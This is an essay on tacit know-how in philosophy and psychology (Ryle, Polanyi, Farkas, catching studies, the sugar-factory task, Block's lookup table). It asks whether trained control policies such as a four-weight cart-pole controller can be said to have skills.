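# Know-how that cannot be put into words, and whether trained policies have it

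## What is being asked about know-how

Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim, play chess or ride a bicycle. People who have it often can't describe it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from this observation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell."

A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers slightly to the right, which brings the wheels back underneath, and then steers back again. According to the University of Cambridge, riders make these tiny corrections constantly and without thinking. To turn right, a rider first steers briefly to the left, which tips the bicycle to the right, and then steers into the bend. Even children do this, and most riders never notice. Polanyi wrote that a cyclist may have no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance and still go on cycling.

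Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what the cyclist has when she knows how to ride but can't say how. One view is that she is in a state that gets something right about balancing a bicycle. That state could have been mistaken, and if it had been, she would fall off. The other view is that nothing in her is right or wrong about anything, and "she knows how to ride" means only that she reliably stays up in a wide range of conditions. The same question now arises for trained policies, which are learned control systems whose competence is stored as a list of numbers.

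### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its modern form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), a lecture to the Aristotelian Society. He complained that philosophers had concentrated on knowledge of facts, and had either ignored knowledge of how to do things or tried to reduce it to knowledge of facts. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is knowledge of a fact, or "knowing that", but knowing how to cook an omelette seems to be a different kind of knowledge.

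In Ryle's best-known example, a clever chess player tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player may memorise all these facts and still lack the know-how to play well, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or can't apply it. Ryle thought the reverse happens too, and that a girl may cook very well without ever having considered any general truths about which steps in a kitchen lead to which results.

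Ryle concluded from cases like these that know-how is a kind of disposition. His opponents, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way to do it. Ryle also argued that their view leads to an infinite regress. Intellectualists have to say that the bad chess player is missing some fact or has the right facts in the wrong form.

Ryle also noticed that telling is a skill of its own. Someone may know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, because advising also requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Polanyi's cyclist may therefore be silent either because there is nothing in her to report or because she is bad at reporting.

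"Cannot be put into words" could mean that nobody can describe the skill, or only that its owner can't, in which case a patient observer may be able to. Ryle wrote that experts "cannot tell us what they know", but he also held that someone can always, at least in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as Izaak Walton did for fishing and Mrs Beeton for cookery.

### States that can be wrong

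Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something and can get that thing right or wrong. This sense of the word has nothing to do with acting deliberately. The belief that the chemist's is open is about the chemist's, and it is wrong if the shop is shut. A state's content is how it represents its object, and we specify it by giving the conditions under which the state is correct. Some mental states may have no content. On one view, a general anxiety with no particular object only affects how everything feels.

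A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if no one ever does. Fragility doesn't represent anything, so there is no mistake when a fragile glass survives a fall.

Abilities look a lot like dispositions. Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's definition of a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. The definition has to be limited to a range of suitable circumstances. For example, Farkas can change the bulb in a recessed ceiling light, but she needs a ladder and has to be sober enough to stay on it. She still has the ability even if she is drunk and falls off.

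A state with content and a disposition are compatible, since the state may be what gives someone the disposition, as a memorised map gives a taxi driver the disposition to reach the destination. The disagreement is over whether know-how requires any such state.

Farkas thinks know-how is clearly directed at things. A sailor's skill, for example, concerns the sails, the rudder, the wind and the waves. But she denies that practical skill aims at truth, and measures it by reliable success instead. A learner swimmer who sinks has failed by that measure, but it is unclear whether anything in her was *mistaken*. People who think so will look for content in her skill, and those who don't will accept that it is only a disposition.

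### Three questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the debate as partly about knowledge (is know-how a distinct kind of it?) and partly about psychology (what sort of state is it?). The psychological part itself contains two issues, so there are three questions to keep apart:

1. The content question: does the state behind the skilled performance have correctness conditions?
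2. The ownership question: does that state belong to the agent, or only to some part of the agent or process inside it?
3. The knowledge question: does it deserve the name of knowledge?

It is tempting to think that one answer brings the others with it. It doesn't.

The visual system estimates how far away things are partly by comparing the images from the two eyes. In a 3D cinema it gets the distances wrong, placing a spaceship in front of the screen when there is only the screen. The process therefore seems to involve states with content, since they can be in error. But the viewer has never compared the two images and wouldn't know how to; a part of her does it. Farkas rules out such automatic workings of perception by insisting that the *agent* must be trying to do something. Depth vision is thus a case where the answer to the content question is yes but the answer to the ownership question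 is no.

Another of Farkas's cases, a circus bear riding a bicycle, points the other way. Nobody would credit the riding to the bear's inner ear rather than to the whole animal. But this doesn't show that the bear is in a state that is correct about bicycles. It may be, or months of rewards may have left it with only a set of responses that keep it upright. Someone who takes the second view can consistently say that the ability belongs to the bear and has no content.

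In another example, Charlie wants to change a light bulb. He asks a man who knows nothing about light bulbs, and the man makes up instructions that happen to be correct. Charlie believes them, follows them and changes the bulb. He has true beliefs about how to do it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't *know* that turning the bulb left loosens it, because he is right only by luck. They disagree about whether he knows how to change the bulb. Some say that he obviously does, since he can do it whenever he likes. Farkas says that he doesn't yet have practical knowledge, but might gain it if he kept using the instructions and came to appreciate that they work.

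Ordinary speech is little help here, because people use "know" very freely. Farkas quotes a news report that ants know how to medicate themselves against a fungus, and a psychology paper on what eighteen-month-old infants "know" about the grammar of noun phrases. If every such remark were literally true, most theories of knowledge would be ruled out from the start. She proposes deciding which achievement one wants to study and then studying it.

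### A controller with four weights

A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions. Policies can be very large, but the smallest useful one fits on one line and does something close to what the cyclist does.

The task is a standard exercise for learning systems, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* sets out the rules. A pole stands upright on a cart, attached by a joint that swings freely, and the cart moves along a frictionless track. At every step the controller must push the cart left or right, always with the same force. The attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Keeping a broomstick upright on your palm is the same sort of problem, and so, roughly, is steering a bicycle.

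Four numbers go in: the cart's position *x*, its speed *v*, the pole's angle *θ* (in radians) and the speed *ω* at which the pole is turning. Positive numbers mean "to the right". The controller multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s* = 1.0*x* + 1.7*v* + 19*θ* + 3.5*ω*

If *s* is positive, it pushes right. If *s* is negative, it pushes left. That is the whole policy.

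Suppose the cart is 0.5 to the right of centre and drifting left at 0.2. The pole leans right by 0.03 radians, a little under two degrees, and is swinging back to the left at 0.1. Then

*s* = 0.5 − 0.34 + 0.57 − 0.35 = 0.38

and the controller pushes right, which moves the cart back under the leaning pole. Now change one thing and let the pole swing back faster, at 0.3. The last term becomes −1.05, the sum drops to −0.32, and the controller pushes left. The pole still leans right, but it is already returning quickly, and another push to the right would help to throw it over the other side.

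The positive weight on position brings the cart back to the centre, even though its sign looks like a misprint. If the cart sits too far to the right with the pole upright and everything still, the controller pushes it further right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left, towards the centre, to get back under it. A cyclist who steers left in order to turn right is using much the same trick.

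These weights come from an experiment in which Kundu (2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*) asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write the weights of a pole-balancing network with no training and no chance to test them. Claude set all but six of the network's 4,610 weights to zero. In each of three attempts, the network balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, averaged over 100 test runs, while random pushing lasts 22.5 steps on average. More commonly, a training procedure finds the weights by trial and error, and the result is rarely so simple. The policies that Kundu trained to play Atari games, for example, have 13,586 weights each.

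This controller can't describe its skill because it has no words, although an outsider can state the skill completely in one line of arithmetic. The cyclist has the words "steer", "left" and "lean" but still can't produce the description. The controller's silence, by contrast, is not evidence about whether it has hidden knowledge. Language models raise the opposite problem. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts the craftsman, who knows that she can't explain herself, with language models, which produce fluent explanations whether or not those explanations match the processing behind their answers. If that is right, the ability to explain a skill is poor evidence of whether a system has it.

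The three questions still apply. The question about content arises if, for example, the angle sensor slips and reads zero when the pole leans right by 0.03. In the first situation above, the sum is then −0.19 instead of 0.38, and the controller pushes left when it should push right. We could say that the controller has got the angle wrong, or that it has done what it always does with those four inputs and the only mistake is in our description of the input as "the angle". I don't think the arithmetic settles this, because it is the same on both readings.

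The arithmetic can't settle this, since it is the same on both readings.

It is hard even to ask what the skill belongs to in this case, because the controller is a single weighted sum and not part of a larger agent. One could say that the skill belongs to the whole system, or that there is no agent for it to belong to.

Luck also matters to whether a policy has knowledge. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights of 10,000 networks at random for each of several simple designs and tested every network on 20 attempts, with no learning. In the simplest design, which only takes weighted sums, over 3% of the networks solved a 200-step version of the task, averaging more than 195 steps. Such a network balances the pole because its weights happened to be right, just as Charlie's instructions happened to be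 right. If Charlie lacks know-how because of how he got his instructions, then it also matters how a policy got its weights, which we can't tell from watching it balance the pole.

### What hangs on the answer

To credit something with know-how in Ryle's demanding sense is partly to predict how it will respond when things go wrong, so the choice of description matters. Ryle distinguished drill from training. A circus seal, drilled in its tricks, performs them blindly, while a recruit who learns to shoot and read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. Suppose someone swaps the wires on the cart's motor, so that "left" now pushes the cart right. A person at the controls would drop the pole a few times and then reverse her pushes. The four-weight controller would push the wrong way at every step, on this and every later attempt, because nothing in it can change the weights.

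Whether the cyclist's state has content also affects how we explain what she does. If it does, "she steered right because she registered that she was falling right" can be literally true, and a false registration can explain a crash. If she has only a disposition, the explanation is that she is the sort of rider who steers right in such conditions, which is still informative but leaves open what inside her produces the steering. Similarly, a policy may be aiming to keep a pole upright, or it may merely act in ways that keep it upright, and the two descriptions can support different predictions about what it would do in a new setting.

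Questions about know-how also bear on credit and blame. Farkas suggests that we call people knowledgeable partly to flag the ones we can rely on, as informants or as performers. We also care whether a performance was the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Ryle's example of a clumsy man who trips and a clown who tumbles on purpose. The two falls may look alike, but only the clown's shows know-how. Similarly, if a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, it matters to investigators whether the policy registered the pedestrian and drove on, or failed to register the pedestrian. In the first case they would examine how the policy uses its information, and in the second they would examine its sensors and training. Neither finding would show by itself that the robot can properly be blamed. For that, the robot would also have to be an agent, and the policy's internal state would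 have to belong to that agent.

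## What skilled people can and cannot say about their skill

A cyclist who "can't explain how she does it" may be in any of four situations. She may be able to demonstrate what she does but have no words for it. She may describe it but leave out steps. She may give a full, confident description that is false. Or she may not know that she has learned anything.

Someone who can't describe how to tie a bowline knot may still be able to tie one slowly while a beginner watches and copies. She can separate the movements and put them in order, and lacks only the words to describe them. Athletes often talk as if they were in this position. When people asked the American football player Walter Payton about his moves, he answered, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it" (quoted in Minds Online, a web conference on philosophy).

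Even people who teach a skill often leave out steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a full list of steps that they had compiled with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge. They explained how to perform fewer than 4 of the 27 actions on the list.

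The teachers also took part in a structured interview about the operation. They described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, so they could state a good part of what they had left out when asked the right question. Three teachers is a very small sample. The list of steps also came from surgeons' own descriptions, so it would omit any part of the skill that no surgeon can state.

The best-known example of someone who didn't know he had learned anything is the amnesic patient H.M., who improved at new motor tasks without remembering that he had practised them. People with normal memories can show a milder form of this unawareness. In *Implicit Learning of Parity and Magnitude Associations with Number Color*, people saw numbers whose colours usually depended on whether the number was odd or even, or on whether it was large or small. Of 36 people who filled in a questionnaire,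 only two reported noticing a link with odd and even, and five a link with size. Yet when the researchers asked directly which colour went with a number, people chose correctly more often than chance.

False accounts of a skill are especially informative. If someone confidently describes a method that would fail, she must be succeeding by some other method, whereas someone who says nothing may just be unsure of herself. But we can only recognise a false account if we know how the skill works, and nobody knows how most everyday skills work. Catching a high ball is one of the better understood skills.

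### The geometry of a catch

When a ball is flying high and straight towards a fielder, she has to decide very early whether to run forward, run back or stay where she is. In 1968 Seville Chapman showed that she can tell which to do from the angle at which she looks up at the ball.

Call the angle of her gaze above the horizontal *α*. Its tangent is the height of the ball above her eyes divided by the horizontal distance between her and the ball. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball start at eye level with upward speed *u* and horizontal speed *v*. After *t* seconds its height is

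*y* = *ut* − ½*gt*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball returns to eye level at time *T* = 2*u*/*g*. This means that *u* = ½*gT*, and putting that into the formula for the height gives

*y* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*)

The ball comes down at a distance *vT* from where it started. If the fielder is standing there, the horizontal distance between her and the ball is *vT* − *vt*, or *v*(*T* − *t*). Therefore

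tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*v*)

The factor *T* − *t* cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If she stands *d* metres too far back, the distance becomes *v*(*T* − *t*) + *d*, so the factor no longer cancels and the rate changes during the flight.

For example, let the horizontal speed be 15 m/s, the upward speed 20 m/s and *g* 10 m/s². The ball stays up for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres away. Here is the tangent of the gaze angle for three fielders who stand still:

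| Time | Height of ball | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If the fielder stands at 60 metres, the tangent goes up by a third every second. At 50 metres it goes up by 0.43, then 0.57, then 2.00, because the ball is about to pass over her head. At 70 metres it goes up by 0.27, then 0.23, then 0.10, and the tangent will drop to zero as the ball lands in front of her. So she should run back if the tangent is rising faster and faster, and forward if its rise is slowing. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed or where it will land.

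The rule also works when the fielder is running. Suppose the fielder at 70 metres runs forward at 2.5 m/s, just fast enough to reach the 60-metre mark after 4 seconds. The distance between her and the ball is now 17.5(4 − *t*), and the tangent is about 0.29*t*, which again rises steadily. A fielder who adjusts her speed to keep the tangent rising steadily will meet the ball.

Real balls slow down in the air, and a well-hit baseball can lose up to 40% of its distance this way. McLeod and Dienes (1996) tested whether people follow the rule anyway in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*. They filmed six skilled fielders running for balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The fielders kept changing speed in a way that held the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. They ran more slowly when they had less far to go, although it would have been safer to get there early and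 wait. This suggests that they didn't know where the ball would land.

### What catchers say about their gaze

When the tangent rises steadily, the angle rises more and more slowly. The fielder at 60 metres looks up at about 18 degrees after one second, 34 after two and 45 after three. Her gaze keeps rising while the ball is falling, because the ball is also getting closer.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied what people who can catch know about how they do it. In the first of three experiments, they asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games to imagine catching a ball thrown from 20 metres away and to say how they would know whether to move. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how to use it was wrong. Some of the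 others said they would know from "experience" but couldn't say what it had taught them.

The rest said they knew they were in the right place if the ball reached its highest point halfway between the thrower and themselves. This can't be how they do it, because fielders start running before the ball peaks, air resistance makes the flight lopsided, and someone standing in line with the ball sees nothing special happen at the peak.

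To test whether people know about their gaze but don't think to mention it, Reed and colleagues' second experiment explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change for five different throws. Judges marked each description. Average scores reached 98% for some throws, but the average was 28% for a ball caught in front of the eyes, which is how people catch it when they follow the rule. Most people said that their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this throw as about the others, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

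In the third experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and after each throw they picked the best of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. They averaged 53% for catches in front of the face, compared with 44% when they had only imagined the throw. Reed and colleagues also looked at each student's catch closest to eye level. The video showed that all nine students' gaze had risen at a decreasing rate, but only one student chose that description. Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

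"Up and then constant" is a passable description of something that rises more and more slowly. Reed and colleagues argue that the change must be large enough to detect, because people in an earlier experiment had controlled the tangent at angles of more than 50 degrees, well above the 35 or so in this one. That shows the visual system can use the change, but the six students' mistake is still mild. The more striking evidence is the two who reported the opposite of what had just happened, and the majority in the second experiment who expected their gaze to come down.

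The mistake probably comes from picturing the throw from the side. The ball rises and then falls, so it seems that the eyes following it must too. If a fielder ran in a way that made this true, she would never catch the ball, so her stated belief can't be what guides her running.

Reed and colleagues suppose that the rule is stored in the strengths of connections between catchers' neurons, not as an unconscious sentence about angles. As support, they describe a small artificial network that McLeod and a colleague bred by repeatedly selecting and mixing the versions that got closest to the ball. Its input was the changing gaze angle, and its output was acceleration forwards or backwards. After about 50 generations, it ran so that the angle rose at a decreasing rate, as people do.

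### Running a sugar factory

People can struggle to explain how they do tasks that resemble office work, as well as physical ones like catching. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) put volunteers in charge of a simulated sugar factory. At each step, the volunteer chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. The goal was to reach a target output and stay there. Output depended on the previous output as well as on the new workforce, so the same number of workers could give different results.

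People got better at controlling the system with practice, but their scores on a written questionnaire about how it worked did not improve. When Berry and Broadbent taught people the principle behind the system, questionnaire scores went up but control did not improve. When asked to write down their method, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others offered remarks such as "increasing and decreasing the work force to change the sugar level", which would not help anyone control the system.

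In 1989 William Stanley and colleagues tested such explanations on other people. Their participants wrote instructions for the task every ten trials, and newcomers then tried to follow them. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that the instructions helped the newcomers only if the writer produced them about 40 trials after her own performance had improved. People evidently became good at the task before they could explain how to do it, though some could eventually explain it.

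### What a questionnaire may miss

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed decades of such experiments and concluded that none had satisfactorily shown unconscious learning. They set two requirements. The Information Criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that is actually responsible for the performance. The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test that can detect everything relevant that the person consciously knows.

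People can seem unaware of what they are doing when researchers ask them about the wrong thing. In the 1950s, psychologists had people say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to produce more plurals, apparently without knowing why. In 1961 Donelson Dulany found that they were deliberately staying within one kind of thing because they thought they should, while the experimenters had been asking about plurals. Someone who had won approval for "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also a plural.

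Shanks and St. John suspected that something similar had happened in the sugar factory. A volunteer might only remember what had worked in particular situations, so questions about general principles would miss what she knew. Dienes and Berry report later experiments that supported this idea. People did much better when asked which workforce to choose in situations from their own earlier attempts, but did badly in situations the experimenters made up. So they had learned a collection of cases, which a suitable question could reveal.

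The Sensitivity Criterion is harder to meet. Someone who fills in a questionnaire afterwards, away from the screen, lacks most of the cues she had during the task, and she may not report half-formed ideas. A single open question can miss a lot, as shown by the surgeons who remembered another eleven steps when prompted.

Dienes and Berry agreed that well-chosen questions can usually draw out the knowledge, but denied that this makes it conscious in the ordinary sense. They proposed asking instead whether people know that they know. One sign that they don't is that they do better than chance while believing they are guessing. Another is that their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. By this standard, knowledge can be unconscious even though a multiple-choice test reveals it. The people who picked the right colours for numbers may be an example, though choosing correctly without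 having noticed a pattern isn't quite the same as believing you are guessing.

The catching experiments meet both criteria better than the sugar factory experiments do. Reed and colleagues asked about something people can report in principle, since everybody can tell whether they are looking up or down. In the third experiment, they also asked immediately after the catch and included the right answer among the options. People who keep quiet may have knowledge that they don't trust, but that doesn't explain well why someone would confidently give a wrong answer.

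It is less certain that fielders use the gaze rule. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) analysed eleven people chasing balls in virtual reality, where the experimenters could raise or lower gravity by 10%. The participants' paths fitted a model in which fielders keep predicting where the ball will land by combining what they see with an expectation of normal gravity and of the ball's size. If this model is right, Reed and colleagues were wrong about the rule, and the people who credited "experience" were somewhat closer to the truth, since experience could teach them what to expect of gravity.

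Reed and colleagues argued that even if a rival theory is right, whatever fielders use must be so closely tied to the angle of gaze that anyone conscious of it could work out how the angle changes. This argument is less convincing if fielders combine several cues into a prediction, although the predictive model still uses the rate at which the gaze rises as one of its inputs. Whichever theory is right, most of the students misdescribed how their own gaze had just moved.

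### How much of the evidence holds up

Newer work has criticized laboratory studies of unconscious learning. Many of these studies use contextual cuing, in which people search for a target on a screen and get faster when the same layouts are repeated. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 such studies and argued that many were too small to detect awareness even if it was present. *Regressive research* gives the figures for 67 experiments, each of which had found no significant awareness. Pooled, they showed a small but clear amount of awareness, about 0.16 of a standard deviation. The tests had an average power of about 0.2, so they would have detected a real effect of the expected size only about one time in five. "No significant awareness" was therefore a much weaker finding than it sounded, though an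 effect this small doesn't prove that awareness produced the learning.

Researchers often try to solve the problem by dropping the participants who seem to be aware. In *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (2026), 9 of 16 participants said they had noticed the hidden pattern, and five scored above chance on a separate forced-choice test. The results were the same without those five, and the paper concludes that the learning was mainly implicit. But scores on such tests depend partly on luck. Someone who is aware of the pattern can still score poorly, so removing the high scorers doesn't ensure that everyone left is unaware.

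*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) recommends better methods but leaves open how much unconscious processing there is. Dienes, Shanks and Vadillo, who had argued on different sides, were among the many researchers who wrote it. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Ian Phillips replied that people would go on disagreeing even if everyone adopted the recommendations, because the dispute is partly about theory. That seems right about the sugar factory, where both sides can agree on which questions the volunteers answered correctly and still disagree about whether someone who thinks she is guessing has conscious knowledge.

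None of this affects the findings about surgeons, since nobody claimed that the missing steps were unconscious in any deep sense. It also does little to weaken the finding that people can catch successfully while holding a belief about catching that would make them miss if they followed it. That finding comes from small samples and one kind of throw, but it doesn't depend on a failure to detect awareness. The stronger claim, that people have knowledge no question could bring out, remains unproven.

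Some philosophers go further and argue that catchers lack the belief that intellectualism requires. The experiments alone don't establish that. They show that a catcher isn't guided by what she says about her gaze, but they leave open whether some other state inside her represents the angle correctly or whether she is merely disposed to run the right way.

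## Know-how as a disposition

Knowing how to catch a ball may just be a disposition to run the right way. Ryle (1949) developed this view in *The Concept of Mind*, arguing that we can fully describe a skill without supposing that a hidden mental performance lies behind the visible one. But he thought a skill was a more complex disposition than fragility.

Brittleness is a disposition to do one thing, shatter when hit. Ryle called such dispositions "single-track" and counted reflexes and habits among them. Many other dispositions show themselves in countless ways. A hard object resists bending, but it also makes a sharp sound when someone taps it and hurts anyone who walks into it. To convey the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show the heroine's actions, words and feelings in many situations, because no single type of action would have been enough.

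Skill resembles pride in this respect. To judge whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck, Ryle would check whether he still gets close when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his shots creep nearer after a miss, and whether he can advise the man beside him. None of these is decisive, but a modest number usually settles the matter. Similarly, a boy who learned chess by watching may be unable to state the rules, but he knows how to play if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks a rule.

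Skill also differs from habit in how it changes. Someone strolling along a pavement takes each step much like the last. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests her footholds, tries not to repeat mistakes and keeps using any trick that works. She is teaching herself to walk there as she walks, or as Ryle put it, "the agent is still learning." In *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, Bengson and Moffett summarize his view of know-how as a disposition that comes from practice, can improve further and shows itself in many ways.

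Ryle pointed out that nobody calls a well-regulated clock intelligent, even though it keeps good time. The clock meets a standard without applying one, as does the four-weight controller that balances a pole. A skilled person, by contrast, regulates herself. She is ready to notice and correct her slips, and to learn from other people's examples.

For Ryle, a skilled person who applies a standard is doing one thing attentively. He rejected the idea that she first consults a rule and then acts on it. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, therefore thinks it is a mistake to class Ryle with philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus, who held that experts perform best when thought doesn't interfere. On Small's reading, Ryle worried constantly that his own account would reduce skill to blind habit.

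### The regress argument

Ryle's main argument against intellectualism was that, if it were true, no one could ever start to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the contemplation argument. It combines intellectualism with the assumptions that whenever someone does something she uses her knowledge of how to do it, and that to use knowledge of a fact she must first contemplate the fact. A cook who wants to make an omelette would then first have to contemplate a fact about how to make one. But contemplating is also something she does, so before that she would have to contemplate a fact about how to contemplate, and so on without end.

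1. She has to use her knowledge of how to make an omelette.
2. According to intellectualism, this is knowledge of a fact, such as that the butter should foam before the eggs go in.
3. So she must first contemplate that fact.
4. But contemplating is something she does, so she has to use her knowledge of how to contemplate the fact.
5. This is knowledge of another fact, which she must contemplate first, and so on.

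She never gets to the eggs. People do make omelettes, so at least one of the assumptions is false, and Ryle blamed intellectualism.

Intellectualists reject the other assumptions. In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet denied that we have to contemplate a fact to use it. When he leaves a room, he uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, but he does so automatically, without stating the fact to himself. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson added that only things done on purpose draw on know-how, so Ryle's clumsy man isn't using knowledge of how to trip. Contemplating a fact needn't be something we do on purpose either, since a driver who brakes at a red light hasn't set out to think about the light. Alva Noë objected that the driver may be thinking about the light on purpose but unconsciously. That is possible, but it would have to happen every time anyone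 used a fact, and there is no obvious reason to believe it does.

The regress also has an employment form, which doesn't require the cook to think about the butter. She still has to use the right fact at the right moment, and that seems to take know-how of its own. If all know-how is knowledge of facts, then knowing how to use the fact about butter is knowledge of a second fact, which she must also know how to use, and so on.

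Intellectualists reply that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action. They also deny that knowledge of facts has no effect until someone does something with it. Stanley also argued that the regress is as much a problem for Ryle as for anyone else, because if using a fact takes further know-how, using know-how presumably does too. Bengson and Moffett cite a similar charge from 1980, which relies on Ryle's own claim that applying a rule is an exercise of intelligence.

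Ryle can answer that exercising a disposition isn't a further act. A cook doesn't have to do anything extra to use her skill, just as a fragile glass doesn't have to do anything extra to break when struck. But as Bengson and Moffett point out, intellectualists can then say the same about knowledge of facts. On both accounts, a person acts intelligently by exercising what she has, whether that is a skill or a known fact, without any further intelligent step.

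The regress shows that using knowledge doesn't require considering it first, which some scholars think is all Ryle meant to prove. It doesn't show that the knowledge used is anything other than knowledge of facts.

### Choosing the right fact

Brian Weatherson and Ellen Fridland have revived the regress argument by asking what makes a performance intelligent, whether or not it is intentional. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing has done something intelligent, even if she never decided to remember. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and applying the right fact is sometimes an intelligent performance, the regress starts again, even if people apply facts without meaning to.

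The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers intellectualists a reply. A tree's rings are evidence of its age, but its age doesn't guide them. Similarly, checking the blind spot may be evidence that the driver knows how to reverse without being guided by that know-how.

But if know-how doesn't guide the check, it is unclear what makes the check intelligent and not just lucky. Small thinks this was Ryle's real question. Someone may know that she can open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door near the lock or ordering a subordinate to open it. Knowing that each of these works doesn't explain why she sensibly picks the knob. She may then still pull the knob off because she doesn't know her own strength. A fact about how to open doors is always general, so it won't specify how hard to push this one.

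In his later work, Stanley leaves such details to automatic mechanisms that apply a person's knowledge to the situation. Small's objection is that the person is then no longer the one guiding the action. He borrows an example from Harry Frankfurt: a mechanism guides the widening of our pupils in dim light, but we don't widen them. This is a fair challenge to Stanley, though Ryle's account is open to a similar one. Calling a well-judged push an exercise of skill means that the person would push well on other doors too, which doesn't explain how she judges the push.

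### Susie and the cigarette box

Someone can also be disposed to succeed without having know-how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie believes that she annoys Joe by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by her tapping on the cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time she tries, but it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy Joe.

This is awkward for the view that know-how is simply ability, which Ephraim Glick defends with qualifications in *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012). Ryle has more to say about Susie, because her disposition is narrow. If her cigarettes come in a silent soft packet, she will smoke all evening without annoying Joe. She might then experiment until she discovers that the tapping annoys him, but that would be *learning* how to annoy him.

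Susie's false belief can't fully explain what she lacks, because most of the catchers in the experiments by Reed and colleagues had false beliefs about their own gaze and still knew how to catch. Unlike the catchers, Susie acts on her false belief. A catcher runs forward if the ball drops short, whatever she believes about her eyes, but nothing Susie does depends on whether she is tapping. A dispositional account can therefore exclude Susie, but only if it specifies which features of the situation a skilled performance has to respond to, and not just how often it succeeds.

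### Block's lookup table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine whose responses would be varied enough to satisfy Ryle. It holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers writes, in advance, a sensible reply to everything someone might type at each point, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

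When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Nobody could build this machine, because even with only 1,000 things to type at each turn, ten turns would require about 10³⁰ stored replies. But the machine seems possible in principle, and Block concludes that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it could reply sensibly to anything.

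The machine would even seem to learn. If someone taught it a new word and later asked it to use the word, it would do so correctly, because the programmers had included that conversation. Block extends the argument to bodily behaviour. If a robot's eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots, only a finite number of series of pictures could occur in a given time, so programmers could list a movement for each series. The robot could then ride a bicycle over ice or in a crosswind by looking up every turn of the handlebars.

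Block denies that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, even though we normally apply the word on the basis of what people say and do. He gives the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. When we learn that Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, we stop crediting him with the good play, and we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of a word. Block would also count Martians as intelligent if they had mechanisms quite different from ours. He excludes only certain kinds of process, such as searching a list of someone else's answers.

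*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. A defender of Ryle might also point out that the machine never practised anything. The machine would then lack know-how, but only if know-how depends on a thing's history as well as on what it would do.

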